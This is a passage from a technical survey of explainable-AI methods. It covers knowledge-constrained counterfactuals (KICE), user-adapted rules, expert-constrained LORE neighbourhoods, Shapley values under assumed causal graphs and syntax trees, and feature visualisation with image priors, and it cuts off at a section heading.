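To find the minimum, KICE generates random points around *x* inside an ellipse that is narrower along the unfamiliar features by a factor of √(1 + λ). If the model gives none of these points a different class, KICE searches slightly larger layers, one at a time, until it finds a point that does get one. It doesn't use the model's internals or its training data, which makes it widely applicable but also means that the suggested patient may not resemble any real one.

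Suppose that, in the bank example, changing an applicant's postcode counts as a change of size 1 and changing their income counts as a change of size 3. The applicant listed income as a familiar feature but not postcode, so KICE adds a penalty of λ to the postcode change. It recommends changing the postcode while 1 + λ is below 3, and switches to income once λ exceeds 2. Either change would lead the model to approve the application. But an applicant who hears only about income won't learn that the model would also have approved them with a different postcode, a change one third the size.

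The remedy is to report how much farther away the chosen counterfactual is than the nearest one found with λ = 0. Here the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. A letter could say that higher income would have been enough, but so would a smaller change in something outside the applicant's list. For a regulator, the bank should name the postcode, because the gap alone shows only that a smaller change exists. Varying λ also shows the point at which the explanation switches. If it switches at 0.1, the two changes were nearly equivalent and the user's list only decided between them, but if it switches only at 50, using the list has left out something much closer to how the model decides.

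Adding samples dilutes the prior in BayLIME but not in KICE, where more random points bring the result closer to the minimum of a cost function that includes the penalty. The randomised-prior control still works, for example with random feature lists of the same length as the user's. If the same features keep appearing in the explanation, the model allows few alternatives, but if they change with every list, the list determined the choice.

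Jeyasothy and colleagues also describe something similar to a reversed prior. They distinguish explanations in the user's language from complementary ones, which avoid the features a user already knows about to teach them something new. They propose the complementary kind for other purposes, but running both would be a good way to find out what a user's list hides. If the bank's method penalised income instead of the postcode, it would recommend changing the postcode at every λ.

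### What KICE costs in distance

The experiments used an artificial data set of two interlocking half-moons, the Boston house prices, and breast-cancer records. Jeyasothy and colleagues compared KICE with Growing Spheres, which ignores the user's list, and with a search that measures distance only along the user's features. The table gives the average squared distance between each input and its counterfactual.

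| Data | λ in KICE | Nearest counterfactual (λ = 0) | KICE | User's features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 4 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 1.48 |
| Boston | 1 | 1.48 | 1.72 | 2.26 |
| Breast cancer | 6 | 8.82 | 10.74 | 22.42 |

The distance to KICE's counterfactuals was 31%, 16% and 22% greater than the distance to the nearest ones, which is a fairly small gap, and KICE changed unfamiliar features much less. On the breast-cancer data, the squared distance along those features fell from 7.27 to 1.25. Allowing changes only to the user's features increased the total distance far more and produced no counterfactual for 20% of the half-moon inputs and 11% of the breast-cancer inputs. The table omits those inputs, so it probably understates how restrictive the strict version is.

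The values behind these averages vary widely between inputs, and no real users took part. To simulate a user, Jeyasothy and colleagues trained a shallow decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) on the same data and took the features that appeared in it. This simulated user therefore knows the features that best predict the answer. Real applicants and patients may know less useful ones, which could make the gap a good deal larger. The researchers also chose the values of λ "to observe interesting results". They report that KICE has the lowest total cost of the three methods, but KICE minimises exactly that total, so the result mainly confirms that the search works.

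*A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to surrogates like LIME's with a second method, KISM. The safeguard in KICE doesn't automatically carry over, because a surrogate fits the model to some degree, while a counterfactual either changes the model's decision or doesn't. The 2022 paper had already sketched a cost function for surrogates, with one term for how badly the surrogate fits the classifier and another for the number of features outside the user's list. With a function like that, a large enough λ would select a surrogate made entirely of familiar features even if it fitted the model poorly. The gap to report would then be the loss of fit compared with λ = 0.

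### Rules that suit the reader

A user's vocabulary can change an explanation even when the features stay the same. Mahya and Fürnkranz (2025), in *Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences*, start with if-then rules taken from a few trees of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They arrange the terms in a graph of general and specific concepts, and each user weights every concept from 0 to 1. The method then rewrites the rules with the concepts the user prefers. In income data, for instance, "education = Masters" becomes "higher education" and "work time ≥ 59.8" becomes "overtime".

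When the method merges two rules, it multiplies the merged rule's quality (a measure of how well it predicts the data) by the user's average preference for its terms, and keeps the rule if the product reaches a threshold. Preference can therefore compensate for poorer prediction. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would reject a rule with quality 0.9 and preference 0.5 (product 0.45) but keep one with quality 0.6 and preference 0.9 (product 0.54).

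The reported loss of accuracy is small. On heart-disease data, accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.868 for one simulated user and to 0.846 for the other, while the first user's preference score rose from 0.225 to 0.496. But the preference score was almost bound to rise, because it uses the same weights that shaped the rules. ChatGPT supplied those weights, playing a cardiologist and a patient in the heart-disease case.

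Mahya and Fürnkranz also scored each user's rules with the other user's weights, which amounts to a swapped-prior control, although they don't present it as one. On the hepatitis data, with the first user's weights, the original rules scored 0.293, the rules adapted to that user scored 0.474, and the rules adapted to the other user scored 0.460. The other user's rules therefore achieved more than 90% of the improvement. On the heart-disease data, the first user gained almost nothing from the other user's rules (0.230 against 0.225). So the method sometimes adapts to the individual and sometimes mostly produces wording that scores better for anyone.

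Accuracy here means agreement with the correct answers in the data, and the paper doesn't report how often the rewritten rules agree with the model. The difference matters because a broader word makes a rule cover more cases. A rule about people with a master's degree doesn't apply to those with a bachelor's degree, but "higher education" presumably covers both. One could check the new rule by collecting the inputs that only it covers and seeing what the forest predicts for them.

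### Expert-made neighbourhoods

Experts can also influence which altered copies of an input are given to the target model. *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI* (Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan et al., 2025) uses LORE, a relative of LIME that fits a small decision tree to the altered copies and extracts if-then rules from it. The target models were random forests that predicted COVID-19 levels in Spanish provinces and classified the movements of fishing vessels. Randomly altered copies can be absurd, such as a vessel whose minimum speed is higher than its median speed. Hard constraints discard or correct these, and soft constraints make some features more likely to change than others.

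The target model still labels every copy, so the expert can influence which copies it labels but can't change the labels. Leaving out impossible vessels seems a clear improvement, since the forest's output for them is little evidence of how it classifies real ones. The soft constraints are riskier, because a feature that rarely changes in the copies is unlikely to appear in the rules, however much the model depends on it. For the vessels, the priorities came from decision trees trained on the labelled data, so they reflect which features separate trawling from anchoring in the data, which may not be the features the forest uses. The two sets may be similar, since the forest was 98% accurate.

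On the vessel data, the copies constrained by the expert were far more realistic than random ones, as measured by energy distance, which is zero when two datasets have the same distribution. Their distance to the training data was 13.6, compared with 111.9 for the random copies. LORE's own genetic search, which had no expert constraints, did slightly better at 12.9. On the COVID-19 data, the random copies were closer to the training data than the expert's, at 0.38 against 1.75, and Cappuccio and colleagues name no clear winner for that dataset.

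They had expected better copies to yield better explanations, but report that this didn't happen. One rule predicted the second-highest COVID-19 level because one earlier week had not been at that level and another had not been at the highest. It is hard to see how these conditions explain the prediction. They attribute the problem to LORE, which looks for the fewest conditions that separate the classes and treats features as independent. They conclude that domain knowledge in the copies is necessary but insufficient for explanations that match human reasoning, though their experiments give much stronger evidence that it is insufficient than that it is necessary.

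The constraints made the explanations shorter. For one vessel, the tree built from random copies had 153 leaves and used nine features, while the tree built from copies that followed the expert's constraints had three leaves and used two features. The forest's behaviour near that vessel may be simple once the impossible copies are gone, or the soft constraints may have varied little besides the features they favoured. Cappuccio and colleagues compare the realism of the copies and the complexity of the rules, but not how often each tree agrees with the forest. Testing every tree on the same set of realistic vessels would measure that. Shuffling the priorities while keeping the hard constraints would then show whether the tree still uses the same two features.

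## Shapley values with an assumed causal graph or sentence structure

Shapley values, like the rules that LORE extracted for fishing vessels, depend on which altered inputs the target model receives. Computing a Shapley value involves replacing the values of left-out features, and some versions choose the replacements using a causal graph. Two analysts can then get different Shapley values for the same prediction by the same model only because they drew an arrow in the graph in opposite directions.

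### Dividing a prediction among features

Lloyd Shapley devised his values in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output. Imagine revealing the features one at a time. Each feature gets the change in the expected output at the moment it is revealed. That change depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. Write *v*(*S*) for the expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known. With *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

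φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that excludes *i*, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists four axioms and states that only this formula satisfies all four. Efficiency means that the values add up to the whole difference. Linearity means that the values for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's values. Nullity means that a feature that never changes *v* gets a value of zero, and symmetry means that two features that always change *v* by the same amount get equal values.

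All four axioms concern *v*, but a trained model doesn't define *v*. A model that takes two inputs can't run on only one, so the analyst needs a rule for filling in the missing one.

### One model under four rules

In a simple example, the model *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₂ takes two features and ignores the first. Both features have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the two features' Shapley values must sum to 1. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) work through the same case in *Causal Shapley Values*, with letters instead of numbers.

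Under any of the rules, *v* is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 when both are. It is also 1 when only *x*₂ is known, because *x*₁ makes no difference to the output. So *x*₁ contributes 1 − 1 = 0 if it is added second, and *v*({1}) − 0 if it is added first. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is half of *v*({1}), and *x*₂ gets the rest. Both Shapley values therefore depend only on *v*({1}), the expected value of *x*₂ when all we know is that *x*₁ = 1.

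The marginal rule draws *x*₂ from its overall distribution and ignores *x*₁. That distribution has mean 0, so *v*({1}) = 0, and *x*₁ gets 0 while *x*₂ gets 1. The analyst needs a sample of data but doesn't have to assume how the features are related.

The conditional rule draws *x*₂ only from cases in which *x*₁ = 1. For standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8, the average of *x*₂ in those cases is 0.8, so *x*₁ gets 0.4 and *x*₂ gets 0.6. To use this rule, the analyst has to estimate how the features vary together, often by assuming a distribution such as the multivariate Gaussian.

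Frye and colleagues' asymmetric rule also draws from the conditional distribution, but it averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If *x*₁ causes *x*₂, only the order with *x*₁ first remains, so *x*₁ gets the full 0.8 and *x*₂ gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. People supply the list of which features precede which, and the list can be incomplete.

The causal rule, which Heskes and colleagues introduced, keeps all the orders but changes how *x*₂ is drawn. It uses the value *x*₂ would have if someone *set* *x*₁ to 1, which can differ from its value in cases where *x*₁ happens to be 1. If *x*₁ causes *x*₂, setting *x*₁ to 1 raises the average of *x*₂ to 0.8, and *x*₁ gets 0.4. If *x*₂ causes *x*₁ instead, setting *x*₁ leaves the average of *x*₂ at 0, so *x*₁ gets 0. The user has to supply a causal order, which may be partial. For features with the same place in the order,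 the user also has to state whether a hidden common cause links them or whether they influence each other.

The table gives the credit that the unused *x*₁ receives.

| Rule | *x*₁ causes *x*₂ | *x*₂ causes *x*₁ | Hidden common cause | Mutual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Asymmetric | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Causal | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

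All four columns use the same model, input and data distribution, so no amount of data on these two features would show which column is right. The totals don't help either, because the two credits add up to 1 in every column.

Leaving out the causal graph doesn't quite avoid the problem. Heskes and colleagues proved that the causal rule gives the marginal values if a hidden common cause links all the features, and the conditional values if all the features influence each other. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the causal rule also gives the marginal values if the features are unrelated.

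Asymmetric Shapley values can change when an arrow is added to the causal graph, even if the arrow has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0), the output is 0 and the average is ½, so the two features' values must sum to −½. Learning either feature alone leaves the expected output at ½, and then learning the other lowers it to 0, so the feature learned second gets the whole −½. Averaging over both orders gives each feature −¼. If the analyst adds an arrow from the first feature to the second with a causal strength of zero, the asymmetric values become 0 and −½, while the causal Shapley values stay at −¼ each.

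### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it is a mistake to credit a feature the model doesn't use. In their example, two binary features are always equal and the model returns the first. Under the conditional rule, the second feature gets +¼ or −¼, depending on the input. The nullity axiom doesn't prevent this, because learning the second feature's value changes *v* even though *f* doesn't use it.

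Their argument rests on the distinction between a real feature and the number entered into the program. Typing a new income into a loan form doesn't change the applicant's age or postcode. Within the program, the inputs cause the output, regardless of how the real features affect each other. Intervening on one input therefore leaves the others with their usual distribution, which is the marginal rule. This argument is hard to fault if the question is what the program uses.

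Frye and colleagues object that the marginal rule tests the model on people who can't exist, such as a husband who has never married. That is harmless for *f* = *x*₂, but a neural network may behave strangely on such inputs, and the marginal values will then partly describe behaviour that never occurs in use. They also want explanations to reflect how the world produces the data. They trained a network to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, and placed age, sex, native country and race before all other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. They say this is because sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours. The asymmetric value is useful for studying how income predictions differ between men and women, but it would mislead someone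 who took it as a measure of how much the network relies on the "sex" column.

Heskes and colleagues make a similar case with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, mostly temperature. The asymmetric values emphasised the season most, and the causal values divided the credit between the two. They find the causal explanation the most natural because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December, and they cite psychological work on how people compare events with what is normal. They leave it to later user studies to check whether practitioners agree, though even agreement would mainly be evidence that the explanation is plausible.

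In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They call the marginal rule "interventional", as Janzing and colleagues do. The name can cause confusion with the causal rule, which also relies on interventions, but on features in the world instead of the model's inputs.

To compare the marginal and conditional rules, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict whether they would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). The marginal rule gave BMI no credit, while the conditional rule gave it some and gave the other features less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the conditional rule could help reveal when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its designers excluded, but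 say a simple correlation analysis could do that too.

For loans, they favour the marginal rule. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features under both rules, then changed as many as ten features to their average values, in order of rank. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more. But in such a model, moving a feature to its average changes the risk score by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value, so the marginal ranking had a built-in advantage. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

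Chen and colleagues illustrate the conditional rule with gene discovery. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 true genes because it gave some credit to genes the model had dropped. When they switched to an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, the model's own weights already shared much of the credit. This suggests that a researcher who is interested in the genes might do better to change the model than the explanation method.

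*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also matches the rules to purposes, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy. Much of the controversy seems to disappear once people say which question they are asking. Janzing and colleagues are right about what a model uses, and Chen and colleagues say that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. Crediting an unused feature is an error only if someone presents the credit as a fact about the model's calculation, but a chart headed "feature importance" more or less does this. Readers may not notice the trade-offs. The analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* rated as clearest a version that treats every left-out feature as independent, although this makes impossible inputs even more common.

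A causal graph doesn't guarantee realistic inputs. In an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), an applicant can fail a check only if their credit variable is 0. For an applicant called Bob, the causal rule sets "check failed" to yes and draws the credit variable freely, which produces impossible applicants who failed the check even though their credit variable isn't 0. The calculation has no value for these cases, so all three of Bob's Shapley values are undefined.

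### What happens when the graph is wrong

Little research has yet examined how errors in the assumed graph affect the explanations. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), which speeds up the calculation of causal values, lists sensitivity to a misspecified graph as future work. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) compares several graph-based methods but takes the graph as given, so the comparison can't show how much a wrong arrow distorts the attributions.

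*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tests this directly, but on a relative of Integrated Gradients rather than on Shapley values. It corrupts 25%, 50% or 75% of the arrows in the causal graph by removing or reversing true arrows or adding false ones. On a simulated network of genes that regulate each other, the method scored 97.76 for finding the regulators when given the correct graph. Removing or reversing arrows lowered the score, but adding false ones did little harm. The score measures how well the method finds causes in the simulation, so it doesn't show whether the explanations describe the target model.

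A result that stays the same under a wrong graph is reassuring only if the calculation used the graph. In this experiment, adding or reversing arrows would at first have changed nothing, because the simulator's equations read each gene's true causes from fixed columns and did not use the corrupted graph. The researchers had to replace the equations with a learned model, refitted for each graph.

A wrong or incomplete graph can also hide a feature that the model uses. *Causal SHAP* (2025) infers its graph from data and multiplies each feature's contribution by a weight based on its causal effect on the target variable, so a feature with no path to the target gets a weight of zero. But models often rely on features that don't cause the target, like the photographer's watermark by which a classifier recognised horses. Even a correct graph would have no path from the watermark to the label, so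 the method would report zero for a shortcut that users need to know about.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, offer a partial stress test. They combine a fixed order of precedence with adjustable weights, so that a feature with a higher weight tends to come later where the order allows it. In a "priority sweep", the analyst varies one weight and observes how the values change. For *f* = *x*₂ with the conditional draw and no fixed order, equal weights give *x*₁ its usual 0.4. If the weight on *x*₂ is three times the weight on *x*₁, then *x*₁ comes first three quarters of the time and gets 0.6. Extreme weights move it to 0.8 or 0. But if the analyst adds an arrow from *x*₁ to *x*₂, only one order is possible, and *x*₁ gets 0.8 at any weight. Lee and colleagues point out that no choice of weights can delete or reverse an arrow, so the values can stay the same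 throughout a sweep even when the graph is wrong.

### SyntaxShap and the shape of a sentence

Grammar can play a similar role to a causal graph. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word that it modifies or completes. In "The old dog barked loudly", "barked" is the root, "dog" and "loudly" depend on it, and "The" and "old" depend on "dog". *SYNTAXSHAP* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses such trees to explain which words led a language model to predict a particular next word. Its method, SyntaxShap, has four steps.

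1. A parser called spaCy builds the tree and gives each word a level, with the root at level 1.
2. For the word to be scored, the program lists the allowed groups of other words. Each group contains any selection of words from one level, together with every word above that level. No group may contain words from below the scored word's own level.
3. The program runs the model on each group with and without the scored word, and records how much the word changes the probability of the predicted next word. It hides a word by setting the model's attention to it to zero.
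4. The word's score is the average of these changes.

For "old", this leaves six of the sixteen possible groups: no words, "barked" alone, "barked" with "dog", "barked" with "loudly", "barked" with both "dog" and "loudly", and those three words plus "The". SyntaxShap therefore never measures what "old" adds to "dog" when "barked" is hidden. The restriction greatly reduces computation, but it also assumes that these six groups are the ones that matter for the model's output.

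A weighted version, SyntaxShap-W, divides each word's score by its level in the tree, because Amara and colleagues assume that words near the top should count for more. If "barked" and "old" both change the probability by 0.30, their weighted scores are 0.30 and 0.10, a difference that comes entirely from the weighting.

SyntaxShap keeps the nullity axiom, so a word that never changes the model's output scores zero whatever the tree. It gives up the efficiency axiom, so the scores no longer add up to the effect of the whole sentence. The cause is more likely the restricted set of word groups, and the equal weight each receives, than the non-linearity of language models. Amara and colleagues attribute the loss of efficiency to non-linearity, but ordinary Shapley values add up for non-linear models too.

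They tested the method on GPT-2 and the much larger Mistral 7B, with three sets of English sentences: short ones with and without negations, general statements (Generics), and sentences from everyday stories (ROCStories). To measure faithfulness, they kept the half of the words with the highest scores, hid the rest, and calculated how much probability the ten most likely next words lost. Lower numbers are better. In the table, "Feature ablation" hides one word at a time, "Sampled Shapley" approximates ordinary Shapley values, and "Partition" groups words by how strongly they interact.

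| Method | Mistral, negation | Mistral, Generics | Mistral, ROCStories | GPT-2, negation | GPT-2, Generics | GPT-2, ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.577 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Feature ablation | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
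| Partition | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

The two syntax-aware methods did best on all three datasets for Mistral, but hiding one word at a time worked better than either for GPT-2, so the advantage of using the syntax tree depends on the model. Oddly, ordinary Shapley values did worse than random scores for Mistral, which raises doubts about what the measure captures there. The extra weight on high-level words helped only with the short negation sentences and made the results worse for both models on the longer ones.

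These results can't show whether Mistral's predictions follow the tree. Keeping the verb and its subject may preserve more of a sentence's meaning than keeping random words, so a ranking by tree level alone might do well without using the model. Amara and colleagues included random scores among their baselines, but not random trees or a ranking by level. A randomised-prior control could test the tree's contribution by shuffling the words among the positions of each tree, running SyntaxShap again and comparing the results on the same faithfulness measure. If the shuffled trees did equally well, the grammar would have contributed nothing, and the benefit would have to come from something else, such as the use of fewer groups.

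The coherency test has a similar gap. It used 267 pairs of sentences that differed in a negation or in "with" versus "without". In 90 of the pairs, Mistral predicted the same next word for both sentences. SyntaxShap's rankings were more alike for those 90 pairs than for the others, and this difference was larger than for any competing method. But pairs with the same prediction may also have more similar trees, so a ranking based only on the trees could also produce a difference.

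The last test used 22 sentences where Mistral's prediction didn't fit the negation, as in "A father is not a father". Amara and colleagues expected the negation to get little credit, but SyntaxShap ranked it as the most important word in more than 80% of cases. They conclude that the model's reasoning differs from people's and that a faithful explanation needn't match human expectations. That may be right, since "not" can strongly affect a prediction even when the predicted word is absurd. The tree may also have inflated the score, because "not" usually attaches directly to the verb near the top. Deleting "not" and measuring how much the prediction changes would help distinguish these two possibilities.

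Amara and colleagues warn that the parser sometimes produces debatable trees and recommend the method only for grammatically simple English. Even if a tree describes the sentence accurately, the model might process the sentence in some other way.

### Changing the graph and adding an unused feature

The simplest way to check how much the values depend on the causal graph is to recompute them under rival graphs while keeping the model, the input and the data fixed. In the example, reversing one arrow moves the causal credit for *x*₁ from 0.4 to 0 and the asymmetric credit from 0.8 to 0. With dozens of features nobody can try every graph, but an analyst can reverse the arrows that the experts are least sure of and report the range of values. If a feature stays near the top under every plausible graph, its high rank doesn't depend on which expert drew the arrows, though it might still depend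 on an assumption that all the graphs share.

The ignored-feature test adds a feature that the model provably doesn't use, as Chen and colleagues did with BMI. Any credit it gets must come from the data or the graph. The added feature has to be correlated with one that the model uses, because pure noise would get no credit even under the conditional rule. With *f* = *x*₂ and the input (1, 1), an unused feature whose correlation with *x*₂ is ρ gets ρ/2 under the conditional rule. That is 0 for noise, 0.4 for *x*₁ and 0.5 for an exact copy. The test can't detect a wrong tree in SyntaxShap, because a word that the model ignores gets zero under any tree. A wrong tree can only shift credit among words that the model uses.

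Methods that can erase a feature's credit need the opposite test. The experimenter trains a model to rely on a feature, such as a watermark, that the graph disconnects from the target, and checks whether the explanation still gives it credit.

The assumed graph should also appear next to the values. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, already requires users of the causal rule to enter the causal order and state which groups of features have a hidden common cause, so this information can be printed with the results. Heskes and colleagues also show how to split each value into a direct effect, from feeding the feature to the model, and an indirect effect, from the feature's influence on other features. If *x*₁ causes *x*₂, the causal credit of 0.4 for *x*₁ consists of a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 0.4. A reader who sees both numbers can tell that the model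 never used *x*₁. But the direct effects also depend on the assumed graph, so it should be printed even when they are reported. The direct effect of *x*₂ is only 0.6, although the model's output is *x*₂ itself, and it would be 1 if the arrow were reversed.

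## Pictures of what a neuron responds to, made with image priors

Feature visualisation aims to show what a unit of an image network responds to in general, whereas Shapley values and saliency maps explain one output for one input. The method constructs a picture that activates the unit strongly. The unit may be a single neuron, a whole grid of neurons, or the output for a class such as "bell pepper". The prior is an assumption about what pictures look like, and some of what a viewer sees in the constructed picture may come from that assumption.

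### From noise to a recognisable picture

The procedure is the activation maximisation that Beckh and colleagues described, and it usually starts from random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. If *a*(*x*) is the activation that image *x* produces, each step is

*x* ← *x* + ε ∂*a*/∂*x*

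where ε sets the size of the step.

Without a prior, the resulting picture still looks like noise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, show a picture that an early classifier called CaffeNet labels "bell pepper", though no person would recognise one in it. Most combinations of pixel values don't look like anything, and the search can easily find some that excite the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace part of the noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

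Researchers therefore maximise *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*), where *R*(*x*) is large for images that look unnatural. One common choice of *R* adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images but also penalises real edges. Olah and colleagues use another kind of prior, with no explicit λ. Before each step, they shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes can build up.

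These priors improve the texture, but a picture for "bell pepper" may still contain scattered pieces of several peppers. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, produced pictures of whole objects by using an image generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into a picture. Their generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from CaffeNet's activations. Their method searches for the code whose picture most strongly activates the target unit, so it can only produce pictures that the generator can make.

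Olah and colleagues arrange these methods on a spectrum by the strength of the prior. At one end, with no prior, the search finds noise. At the other, it retrieves photographs from a dataset, and a photograph can't show which of its contents the unit responds to. Learned generators, which are close to the photograph end, give the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts came from the model and which from the prior.

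### How a prior lights up a pixel that the unit ignores

The simplest case has two pixels and a linear unit, whose activation is *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Measure each pixel's brightness relative to its average, and suppose that natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which records how the pixels vary together. The logarithm of that distribution is −½*x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x* plus a constant, so the picture should maximise

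*w*·*x* − ½*x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x*

At the maximum the gradient, *w* − Σ⁻¹*x*, is zero. Multiplying by Σ gives

*x* = Σ*w*

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, since neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. A unit with *w* = (1, 0) responds only to the first pixel, but its picture is (1, 0.9), with the second pixel almost as bright. The picture (1, 0) would activate the unit just as strongly, but the prior's penalty for it is 2.63, compared with 0.5 for (1, 0.9).

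Lowering λ doesn't help. With λ in front of the penalty, the solution is Σ*w*/λ, so changing λ changes the brightness of the whole picture but leaves the second pixel at 90% of the first. In the postcode example, a weaker prior brought the result closer to the model's true value, but here the unit doesn't respond to the second pixel at all, so even a very weak prior determines that pixel's brightness.

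In this case the prior only chooses among pictures that activate the unit equally, and the picture is accurate if it is read only as an image that excites the unit. A viewer would be wrong to assume that everything in it matters. A prior can also push a pixel in the direction that lowers the unit's activation. If *w* = (1, −2), the unit responds to a bright first pixel and, more strongly, to a dark second one. Its picture is (−0.8, −1.1), so the first pixel is darker than average even though brightening it would raise the activation.

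A generator that learned from photographs of mowers on lawns might add grass to any picture of a mower, just as the Gaussian prior brightens the second pixel. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues argue that if a picture made for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. That is reasonable with a weak prior, but with a generator like this one, the grass might come from the prior instead.

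### A generator tested on scrambled photographs

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this worry by training three networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For the first network they cut the photographs into quarters and rejoined them in random order, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They visualised all three networks with the same generator. The images for units of ordinary classes often showed whole, sharp objects in natural colours, while those for units of altered classes showed cut-up objects, false colours or washed-out detail.

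This is a form of planted ground truth, and it shows that the generator doesn't impose whole objects and natural colours on every unit. It is weaker evidence that a unit responds to the grass in its picture. Units for the altered classes had learned to respond more strongly to unnatural features, so the search produced pictures with those features. If grass has no effect on a unit's activation, the activation gives the search no signal to remove it.

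The generator also produced its best pictures for CaffeNet, whose activations it had learned to invert, and picture quality tended to fall as the target network's design became less similar. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that greater depth might also lower the quality. A blurry picture from a newer network therefore isn't good evidence that the network has learned blurry features. The researchers also chose their settings by how good the pictures looked, and found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated its unit.

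### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

If a picture shows what causes a unit to activate, it should help people predict how hiding part of a photograph changes the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, with 323 crowdworkers and units from the network InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. A square patch covered a different place in each copy, one chosen to lower the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. The participant had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

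Four groups of participants also saw nine reference images for the unit, and a fifth group saw none. Depending on the group, the references were synthetic pictures made by Olah's method, the photographs that activated the unit most, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Each group had 50 crowdworkers, and two of the researchers did every version themselves.

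| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Mixture | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for the synthetic pictures, but this doesn't change the result. All four kinds of reference helped significantly, but the synthetic pictures didn't help significantly more than the others.

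The group without references knew nothing about the unit, so it serves as a no-access baseline. It still scored 60%, which is 10 points above chance, and the synthetic pictures added only 7 or 8 points more. General knowledge of photographs probably explains much of the 60%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose patch covered the area with less contrast.

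The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they could only roughly cover the relevant part of a photograph, and accuracy varied a lot between units. A more precise task might reveal some advantage for synthetic pictures. But Olah and colleagues had recommended optimisation because it separates causes from things that merely accompany them, and there was no sign in this experiment that it helped people make that distinction.

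### Different routes through the network

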